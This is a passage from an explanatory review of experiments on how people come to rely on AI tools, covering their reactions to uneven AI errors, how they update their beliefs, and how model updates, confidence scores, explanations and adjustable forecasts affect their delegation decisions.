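Researchers often say that AI has a "jagged frontier", meaning that it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether this unevenness makes people less willing to use AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, depending on the group. In half of the groups it failed on the simplest diagrams, and in the other half it failed on the most complex.

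Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would earn 50 cents each time it drew the right one. For each diagram, they named the most they would pay, and a computer picked a price at random. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it, wrote a description and used the tool to draw the diagram. Since a bid determines whether people buy but not what they pay, they do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who doesn't mind risk and expects a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

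| Errors seen in ten attempts | Share of attempts that succeeded | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but when the tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points, the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12 points. Bids measure belief only roughly, because people may also have disliked the risk or doubted that they could write a good description.

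Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .16). Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell slightly more after easy errors. In an exploratory analysis of people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid less than those who saw five hard ones.

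This seems to conflict with the stronger reactions to easy failures in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. But people who saw the tool fail on five easy diagrams also saw it succeed on all five hard ones. With the figures for the woman's assistant, an easy failure and a hard success together favour a weak AI by about 1.6 to 1 (6.6 divided by 4.2). A hard failure and an easy success give the same ratio because, under that formula, only the number of correct answers matters for estimating ability when two AIs attempt the same questions.

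People who judged the tool as they would judge a person could therefore have bid the same in both groups. The experiment shows that participants tolerated an odd pattern of errors when they also saw the accompanying successes, but not that they ignored how hard the tasks were for humans.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI unlike themselves as long as they can predict it. People use calculators without hesitation, even though a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The errors in the diagram experiment followed a simple pattern, which was easier to notice because participants saw the diagrams in roughly increasing or decreasing order of difficulty. The researchers propose testing errors with a less obvious cause, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

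### From one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 American adults had the same AI assistant for three tasks, given in random order: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They decided whether to use the AI on ten problems in each task. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right on three of the grammar problems, six of the travel problems and nine of the picture problems.

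After each problem, participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, and their own answer if they had given one. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

People's beliefs about the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a person's rating of the AI at the end of one task went with a rating about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some of this link could reflect lasting differences between people, since those who generally trusted automation began every task with higher expectations. The main analysis allowed for such differences, but each person changed task only twice, so there was little data for separating them from carryover.

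The random order of tasks provides cleaner evidence. People also began a task with higher expectations if the AI had been more accurate on the previous one. This effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's beliefs at the end of the previous task, so the AI's actual accuracy seems to have affected later expectations through those beliefs.

The researchers treat any carry-over between these tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Some AIs are better than others at most things, so a poor record on grammar is some reason to expect less of the same AI on travel. But a general impression can mislead, as it could have when participants moved from the picture questions to grammar and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 30%.

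### How fast beliefs changed

Within each task, the researchers compared people's ratings with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose a person starts out thinking that the AI is right with probability p, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on S earlier cases. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the rule gives:

new belief = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

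The researchers estimated S by asking people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and would drop to 64% after one wrong answer has an S of about 10. If the AI then gets three of ten grammar problems right, that person should end up at 50%.

On average, people's ratings moved only about half as far as the rule required. The person in this example would end up at around 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy. The rule was based on people's own predictions of how they would react, so they changed their ratings less than those predictions implied. The researchers got similar results whether they left out predictions that made no sense or assumed a fixed S instead.

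In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers re-analysed the data and found that the average hid an uneven pattern. After a problem, 67% of ratings did not change at all, and the rest changed on average by about 95% as much as the rule required. The 95% figure leaves out the weakest reactions, since someone whose opinion changed slightly may not have bothered to move the slider, so it doesn't show that people learned almost perfectly whenever they paid attention.

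Still, some people's beliefs seem to have been stuck. Participants who never changed a rating in all 30 problems stayed about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy throughout a task. The others began almost equally far off but got to within 21 points by the end. The two groups saw results that were about equally surprising given their beliefs, so a lack of contrary evidence doesn't explain the difference.

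People changed their ratings about as often after problems they had delegated to the AI (30%) as after those they had answered themselves (33%). They may therefore have revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy about as readily from seeing its performance as from seeing the results of relying on it, a distinction Steyvers and Kumar draw. But people chose which problems to delegate, so the two sets of problems may have differed in other ways.

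These beliefs predicted whether people delegated to the AI. With the other belief held constant, each 10-point increase in belief in the AI was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and each 10-point increase in self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. The two associations are not very different in size, although the researchers describe belief in the AI as the main driver of delegation. Together, the associations fit the reliance rule, in which people compare the AI with themselves. The researchers did not change either belief experimentally, so it is less certain that these beliefs affected delegation.

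### Using an AI for some tasks and not others

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people could learn from results to use an AI for only one of two kinds of task. They sorted maths problems into an easy set and a hard set. People were right 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI was right 66% of the time on each. The 117 participants picked either the AI or another person to solve each of 60 problems, and found out each time whether their pick had succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind.

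| Final choice | Expected number right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |

Half of the participants worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Of these, 55% made the best choice and 34% chose the AI for everything. For the other half, the researchers removed the AI's human features and described it as a "black box". Of these, 73% made the best choice and 15% chose the AI for everything.

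Human projection can explain why people used the AI too widely. Someone who assumes that a single ability governs everything an AI does will conclude that an AI that beats people on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones. Participants in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues had similar expectations of AI. Presenting the AI as less human may have weakened this assumption, but each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

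Participants also saw the result only for the option they picked, so those who stopped picking people for easy problems stopped seeing how well people did on them. The loss from this mistake was modest here, at 1.2 problems out of 20, but it would be larger if the AI were much worse than people at the easy tasks.

### When a new version replaces a familiar one

People may also have to apply what they learned about one model to its successor. Models change so quickly that Jones and colleagues had moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 by their fourth experiment.

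People can make more mistakes after their AI is updated to a more accurate version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

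Suppose she sees 200 elderly patients and 800 others. She follows the AI on the elderly patients and checks its predictions for the others, catching every mistake.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on elderly patients | 200 out of 200 | 180 out of 200 |
| AI right on other patients | 750 out of 800 | 800 out of 800 |
| AI's overall accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Doctor's final decisions that are right | 100% | 98% |

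The new version makes 30 fewer mistakes, but the doctor makes 20 more because its mistakes are now in cases she has learned not to check. She also spends time checking 800 predictions that are all correct.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

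A score of 1 means the new version makes no new mistakes. In this example, both versions are right on 180 elderly patients and 750 others, so the score is 930 / 950, or 98%. This score counts every patient equally, but among the elderly patients, for whom she relies on the AI without checking, it is 180 / 200, or 90%. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with what a particular user trusts. They propose the overall score because a developer with many users may not be able to track what each one believes.

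In a test of this idea, players of the factory game learned which objects Marvin got wrong. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

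Players earned more after the update that only removed errors. They earned less after the update that introduced new errors than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new error pattern. Under the game's payment rule, a player who knew the old pattern would accept Marvin's advice on 80% of the objects and earn 4 cents for each, an average of 3.2 cents a round. If none of the new errors fell within the old pattern and the player kept following the old rule, the player would accept good advice on 65% of the objects and bad advice on 15%, losing 16 cents each time the advice was bad. Average earnings would fall to 0.2 cents a round. Players recovered as they learned the new pattern, but outside a game people might not see results quickly enough to do so.

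Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining preserves a system's correct predictions. They trained simple systems to predict reoffending, failure to repay a loan and death in hospital, using 200 cases, and then retrained them on 5,000. All of the systems became more accurate, but their compatibility scores (the share of the old system's correct cases that the new one also got right) ranged from 40% to 76%. The researchers could raise compatibility by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old system had got right. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, but a heavy one could reduce it a good deal.

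Even a perfect compatibility score doesn't guarantee that people will use the new version well. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model makes no new mistakes, so its score is 1. But a user who sees it solve advanced problems may assume that it can do all mathematics. She might have given the first model 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it would get right, but give the second 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, of which it would get 200 right and 100 wrong. Whether she is worse off depends on how much the wrong answers harm her and what she would otherwise have done with those questions.

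Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in eight language models by comparing the models' answers with the researchers' predictions of people's beliefs. GPT-4 scored best if people used a model whenever they thought it at least 50% likely to be right. It scored worst if they required 99%, because its successes led people to be too sure of it on other questions. The scores at 99% were very close, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody in the study chose which questions to give each model. All eight models are now outdated, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

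## Does supplying the missing information improve reliance?

People who rely badly on an AI because they lack information should do better once they have it. In the inbox example, the woman who knew only the tool's accuracy would get 15 more messages right per hundred after learning her own accuracy. Real users have been harder to help, partly because researchers have often given them something other than the information they lacked.

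The overall rate at which people follow an AI is a poor measure of how well they use it. Researchers have to separately measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong, and how often they switch when it is wrong and they are right. If an intervention makes people more selective, the gap between these two rates should widen.

### Showing people an AI's weaknesses

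In the experiment reported in *To Err Is AI!*, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews, but participants weren't told its accuracy.

Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 participants "debugged" the AI on eight others. They corrected any highlighting that seemed misleading, judged whether the AI's verdict was right, and then found out whether it was. The remaining 57 assessed the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. The researchers expected debugging to improve people's estimates of the AI and make their reliance more appropriate.

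| People who debugged the AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |

The results supported none of the researchers' three hypotheses. People made less use of good advice and got no better at resisting bad advice. Their accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but changes in reliance did not differ reliably between the groups, including the one that had done no debugging, so people may just have grown tired of the task. Use of good advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's mistakes first. The researchers warn designers against giving a bad first impression, but the order of the examples made no reliable difference.

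The experiment is a weak test of Steyvers and Kumar's proposal, because debugging did not give participants the information they lacked. Their main mistake was underrating the AI. After the first batch, they thought on average that it had been right on 5.8 of the ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. They thought they had got 6.6 right with its help, which was about correct.

How often people agreed with the AI may explain this mistake. Across the experiment, 66% of people's final answers matched the AI's, and people switched in 31% of the cases where they first disagreed with it. If they rarely abandoned an answer that the AI shared, their first answers must have matched the AI's only about half the time. People who were close to guessing would match it about that often however accurate it was, and they may have taken its frequent disagreement as a sign that it was guessing too.

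Debugging gave them no better evidence of the AI's accuracy, because the researchers had arranged for it to be wrong on four of the eight reviews. *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) takes up the idea that examples can teach people where an AI fails. But examples picked to show failures give a false picture of how common failures are. If the woman with the inbox studied four forgeries that her tool had missed and four that it had caught, she might learn to check any message that quotes a real invoice number. Unless someone also told her the tool's overall accuracy, she might conclude that it is right only half the time. The tutorial that He and colleagues tested in 2023 had the same weakness, because the AI was wrong on half of the tutorial's problems.

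### Showing how sure the AI is

Many systems can display a confidence score, which is the AI's estimate of its chance of being right on the case at hand. If the score is accurate, it gives people A(x) in the reliance rule for every case, but they still have to estimate H(x), their own chance of being right.

Suppose the woman's tool accurately gives half of her messages a score of 90% and the other half a score of 60%. She gets 80% of the high-scoring messages right on her own. The low-scoring messages are harder for her too, and she gets only 50% of those right. She would do best to follow the tool on everything, which would get 75% right. If she treats a low score as a reason to trust herself, she gets 70% right. Her trust now rises and falls with the tool's accuracy, as designers hope, but her decisions are worse than if she had never seen the scores and had followed the tool every time.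 *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) therefore separates the hypothesis that scores will make people trust an AI more when it is more confident from the hypothesis that scores will make decisions more accurate.

Low confidence scores seem to make people rely more on their own judgement. According to *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), people using a system for breast-cancer care trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer over a diagnosis when its confidence was low. High confidence raised their trust slightly. The extra caution improves diagnoses only if people are more accurate than the system in cases where its confidence is low.

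Some users make this comparison themselves. In comments collected for *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), one participant said that when they had no confidence in their own answer, they followed the AI regardless of its score. The reliance rule supports this as long as the AI does better than a guess. Another participant looked into the question themselves whenever the score fell below 45. A fixed cut-off like this works well only for someone whose own accuracy stays about the same from case to case.

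Explaining a model's confidence scores may improve people's understanding more than it changes their behaviour. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports two studies in which such explanations helped people understand the model and made them trust it more. Greater trust could lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, so it isn't necessarily an improvement.

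*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7) and reported relying on the AI about equally. People in all three groups were about a quarter of a point more confident when the AI was more certain, so they evidently took some notice of its certainty, but explaining that certainty made no detectable difference.

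### Explaining how the system works

A person can also learn how an AI produces its answers. *From Use to Oversight* tested this with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. When they pressed a key, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

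Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions. Afterwards, 79% of those who had watched the longer video knew that the assistant filtered its suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21% of the others.

The researchers predicted that people who understood the assistant would steer it more actively and let fewer mistakes through. But the two groups asked for suggestions about equally often, accepted a similar share of them (69% with the longer video and 65% with the shorter one) and edited them to a similar extent. Of the accepted suggestions, 23% contained a planted mistake in the better-informed group and 15% in the other, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .084). Relative to the length of their letters,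 the better-informed group accepted nearly twice as many flawed suggestions (p = .015). Their finished letters also contained more errors, but were about as relevant, clear and well suited to the job as the other group's.

This is tentative evidence that the explanation did harm. The researchers compared errors in the finished letters using a one-sided test, which is suited to an effect in the predicted direction, but the effect was in the opposite direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about .025, which is fairly low, but the study made many comparisons. In a pilot with eight people, those who had learned how the assistant worked accepted a smaller share of flawed suggestions than the others did (11% compared with 22%).

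The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much. Those who had watched the longer video did rate it as easier to use, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. Whatever the cause, the explanation did not tell people which suggestions contained mistakes, and knowing more about an AI is of little help if it doesn't help people tell good answers from bad ones. People could find the mistakes by reading the suggestions, and both groups accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than the 40% they would have accepted by picking at random.

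### Showing people how they compare with the AI

Steyvers and Kumar's proposal implies that information about the person using the AI should be the most useful to supply. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of supporting people who were choosing meals for someone with diabetes. Three of the six concerned the person using the AI as well as the AI itself. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the six kinds of support. Only 18 people received each kind of support.

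Before they received any support, people followed the AI's bad suggestions at least as readily as its good ones. They corrected their answer in 42% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right (200 of 481), and abandoned their answer in 46% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong (94 of 203). The AI was right on 77.5% of the questions, but its suggestions raised people's accuracy only from 65% to 68%.

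The kinds of support that involved the person had different effects:

- **Both parties' confidence.** People saw the AI's confidence in its suggestion beside an estimate of their own. Their accuracy improved (p = .004), and they became better at following the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong.
- **Stating one's own confidence.** People entered how sure they were and how sure they thought the AI was. This had no reliable effect on their accuracy (p = .674) or on how well they separated good advice from bad.
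- **A chart of past performance.** People saw the AI's record on the task beside their own. Any gain in accuracy could have been due to chance (p = .092), and they became slightly worse at separating good advice from bad, though not reliably so.

The display of both the person's and the AI's confidence came closest to giving people the two sides of the reliance rule on each question, and it had the clearest benefit. This supports the proposal, but the experiment can't show whether people needed the estimate of their own confidence or would have done as well with only the AI's. The chart also gave people a comparison, but only of overall records, which can't show whom to believe about a particular meal.

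Asking people to state their confidence, by contrast, gives them no information. If someone overrates their own judgement, stating that confidence won't correct it. One participant in this group also said they had already made up their mind by then. The lack of any effect from stating confidence therefore doesn't count against the idea that people need to learn about themselves.

These results are weak evidence, because a modest benefit could easily go undetected in a group of 18. Chen and colleagues also compared each group with its own earlier answers, so a reliable gain in one group but not another doesn't show that the first group's support was better. Their article is inconsistent about the other kinds of support. It attributes an improvement in accuracy to visual explanations in one passage and to written ones in others, and it describes the AI's questions as both improving and reducing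 people's ability to rely on the AI selectively.

Larger experiments provide firmer evidence that people benefit from seeing how they do alone. In Liang and colleagues' dot task, people made more use of a better aid after practising alone on hard displays. In Sieck and Arkes's last experiment, people did so after working through their own record of overconfidence. Simpler graphs and score summaries had no such effect in either line of research, so the information probably has to be hard to misread or ignore.

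### Giving people control instead of information

People may also decline to use a good algorithm because they dislike giving up control. If so, a designer could offer them some control instead of new information. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to make 20 forecasts of either students' percentiles on a maths test or US states' ranks by number of airline passengers. Everyone learned the model's average error, then chose between the model's forecasts and their own. Some could adjust the model's forecasts within limits if they chose to use them.

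| Study | Chose the model when they could not alter it | Chose it when they could adjust every forecast slightly | Chose it when they could change ten of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2: airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3: test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (5), 68% (2) | |

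(Studies 1 and 2 also included a group that saw every forecast and could use it as they liked.)

A little control made people use the model much more, but in these three studies Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in how accurate people thought they and the model were. People can therefore come to rely on a better model without first learning that it is more accurate than they are. Control seems to reduce m, the margin by which a model has to be ahead before people choose it.

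People may instead have chosen the model because they expected their adjustments to make it more accurate. This may explain some choices in the groups with more freedom to adjust. It is less convincing for people who could move each forecast by only two percentiles, since their adjustments could have cut the model's average error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5 at best. These people were about as willing to use the model as those who could move forecasts by ten.

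The experiments don't show that the lack of information was harmless, though. Participants knew the model's average error but not their own, a combination that Steyvers and Kumar suspect leads people astray. Some participants may have rejected the unalterable model because they wrongly expected to beat it. If so, giving participants control got around the problem, but none of the three studies tested whether telling them their own average error would have worked as well.

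A fourth study, with 818 people, is harder to interpret because beliefs changed too. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, and the rest could adjust them, either by up to ten percentiles or freely. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were willing to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not.

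At the end, people who had begun with a model they couldn't adjust thought their own average error was smaller than the model's. Those who had been able to adjust it thought the two errors were about equal, and had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Their estimates were closer to the truth but probably still too favorable to themselves. In the second round, people who chose to forecast alone were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unaltered.

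Being able to adjust the forecasts may have caused this change by making people more satisfied with the model. But it also required them to think about each student, while the other participants only looked at the model's answers. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this experience may have taught people how hard the task was. If so, part of the benefit came from what people learned about themselves.

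Using the model more usually made people's forecasts more accurate, since the model forecast better than most people. It didn't make people good at spotting the model's mistakes, and their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. In Study 2, people who could change ten of the model's forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than people who couldn't change any, but were no more accurate overall. Those who chose the model moved those ten forecasts by 4.2 ranks on average, compared with 1.8 ranks among people limited to small adjustments.

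A tight limit on how far people can adjust a model's forecasts is safest when they have no information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced error but their small ones did not help. These experts sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked. A rule that allowed only small adjustments would have blocked the ones that helped.
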